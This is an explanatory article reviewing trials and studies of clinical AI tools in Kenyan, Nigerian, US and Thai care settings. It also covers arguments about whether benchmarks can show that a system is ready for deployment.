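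*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial, which ran at 16 of the clinics. Three of the paper's authors were Penda employees. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days. The table shows the adjusted odds ratios. A ratio below 1 favours AI Consult for the outcomes in the first two rows, and a ratio above 1 favours it for the others.

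| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30–1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24–2.27 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48–1.55 |

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The raw rates slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted ratio favours AI Consult, though neither result is statistically significant. The two results probably differ because the groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, and another contributed 90 and 585. If failure rates differ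 between clinics or officers, the raw totals can mislead, as in Simpson's paradox.

The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was too small to confirm an effect of that size. A trial needs about 10,800 patients per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more because each officer treats many patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

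It is harder to explain why the records improved so much more than the outcomes. Care may have improved, but most patients would have recovered within two weeks anyway. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A benefit like that might not appear within 14 days. Alternatively, the tool may mainly have led officers to write better notes. This is hard to dismiss because antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition did not clearly improve.

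Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified.

AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, and the investigators attributed no serious harm to the tool. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is a fair description of the records, but the trial didn't establish that patients were better off.

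### A second opinion in Nigerian clinics

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better records mean better care, working with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each health worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and then revised the plan. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which.

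Health workers changed the diagnosis for 41% of patients, the tests for 33% and the prescriptions for 54% in response to the feedback. Nearly all of them found it helpful. Three academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own.

After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

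The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Their review therefore did little to filter out unhelpful advice.

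The on-site physicians are an imperfect standard, since they could be wrong and had gathered their own information from the patient. But this affects both versions of a plan equally, so it shouldn't hide an improvement from one to the other. Because of a software error, physicians also always saw the original plan first during the early weeks. Abaluck and colleagues excluded the physicians' ratings from those weeks, which left 491 of the 660 visits.

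The disagreement between the two groups of physicians raises a question about the Kenyan results, because the reviewers there also worked from records. If the notes omit a symptom, a plan can fit the notes and still be wrong for the patient. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms recorded by the on-site physician, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap. In the World Bank's version of the paper, they conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries.

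### A sepsis alarm and an eye scan in routine use

Two older systems, neither of them a language model, show what can happen after a hospital or health service adopts a model. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, offered a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

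At the alert threshold studied, Epic's model missed 67% of the hospital stays with sepsis. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was revising the model and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

But the same model may have helped patients elsewhere. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, in which a sepsis warning went to the treating staff and a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The pharmacist's involvement may explain much of this, since even a mediocre alarm can be useful if someone acts on it quickly.

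Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, found 97% of cases that needed referral in stored images from Thailand's screening programme, while human graders found 74%. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed its use at 11 Thai clinics. Nurses often took photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections delayed results, and patients whose images were rejected could have to travel to a distant specialist.

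Later results were much better. A 2022 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists detected 84.8%, and their false alarm rates were nearly identical. The early difficulties therefore came largely from the conditions in the clinics.

Few authorised devices seem to have evidence of this kind. According to SoftwareSeni's *the clinical ai benchmark to bedside accuracy gap*, the ARISE Network, a Stanford–Harvard collaboration, found that fewer than 15% of 1,200 AI devices cleared by the US regulator have published outcome data from real use. This figure is second-hand, from a company's blog, so it is only a rough guide. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found just four studies of AI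 tools that help patients decide how urgently they need primary care. All four tested systems that follow fixed rules, so none is evidence about language models.

### What a benchmark can justify

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* that developers should use benchmarks only to find promising systems and should justify deployment with prospective studies. They point out that many systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. In another version of their abstract, they make the stronger claim that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness".

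If systems with modest scores can help patients, then using benchmark scores to select candidates for trials will sometimes exclude a useful system. For example, a strict cut-off on AUC would have excluded Epic's sepsis model before the Cleveland trial.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, take a more conciliatory view and divide the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as whether patients describe their symptoms as fully as doctors do. Researchers can test these with samples of real conversations, and use the samples to build better benchmarks. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, such as whether patients follow the advice and whether a measured result reflects their health. Researchers need behavioural experiments or trials to test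 these.

They applied this division to the experiment by Bean and colleagues, starting from the models' accuracy on their own and making the test more realistic one step at a time:

| Test | Accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full scenario written by doctors | 95% | – |
| One message written by a participant | 83% | 12 |
| Whole conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 |
| Participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 |

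Task assumptions account for the first two drops, which total 31 points, and outcome assumptions account for the last. By this estimate, a better benchmark could have revealed about half of the gap. The division of the 31 points into 12 and 19 depends on the order in which the researchers change the test, but the total doesn't. Bean and colleagues' own count of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, about 69%, gives a similar split, with 26 points for task assumptions and 34 for outcome assumptions.

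Raman and colleagues stress that these numbers come from one study and may not apply elsewhere. Even the last step in the table isn't a health outcome. The participants were not ill, and a real patient might name the wrong condition and still seek the right care.

Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards, short forms that a benchmark's creators fill in once to make its assumptions visible. The questions include who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the necessary information, whether the test allows a conversation, and whether it treats the model's answer as the final decision. A hospital can then compare the answers with how it plans to use a model. A benchmark of complete, doctor-written cases would be a poor match for a chatbot that patients use at home, but a closer one for a tool that reads a specialist's referral letter.

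The card is the first step in what Raman and colleagues call staged evaluation. Next, the hospital collects a sample of real conversations and measures how far the model's performance falls. If the fall is large, developers improve the model before anyone pays for a trial. Once the fall is small enough, the hospital ranks the outcome assumptions by importance, checks whether earlier research has tested them, and runs experiments or trials on the rest. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards change decisions. Some assumptions don't fit neatly into either group.

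### Slow trials and fast models

Trials are slow and companies replace their models within months, so a trial's results may apply to a product that nobody uses any more. The Kenyan trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results appeared in the summer of 2026. Agweyu and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better and that their results reflect a particular point in time.

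The trial itself was fairly quick, however. PATH (2025), the non-profit that sponsored it, announced the launch in March 2025. Enrolment took 12 weeks, and each patient's follow-up took two. The journal received the paper in December and accepted it the following June, so about ten of the 15 months between launch and acceptance came after the last follow-up. Publishing results before peer review would remove much of that delay, but no change in publishing would shorten the wait for outcomes that take years to develop.

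Some findings from an old trial can remain relevant to a newer model. AI Consult's designers can replace GPT-4o without changing the alerts or how officers work. Much of what the trial measured, such as how often officers follow a red alert, depends on the alerts and workflow as well as on the model. But a newer model might raise fewer false alarms or give better explanations, and officers might then trust it more, so researchers can't assume that officers would follow red alerts at the same rate.

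Small behavioural experiments could fill the gap between major trials. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, not counting staff, software and recruitment fees. A company could afford to repeat such an experiment for every major release. The results would show whether people make better decisions with the new model than with a search engine. However, a test on invented symptoms can't detect rare injuries or show whether anyone recovers sooner.
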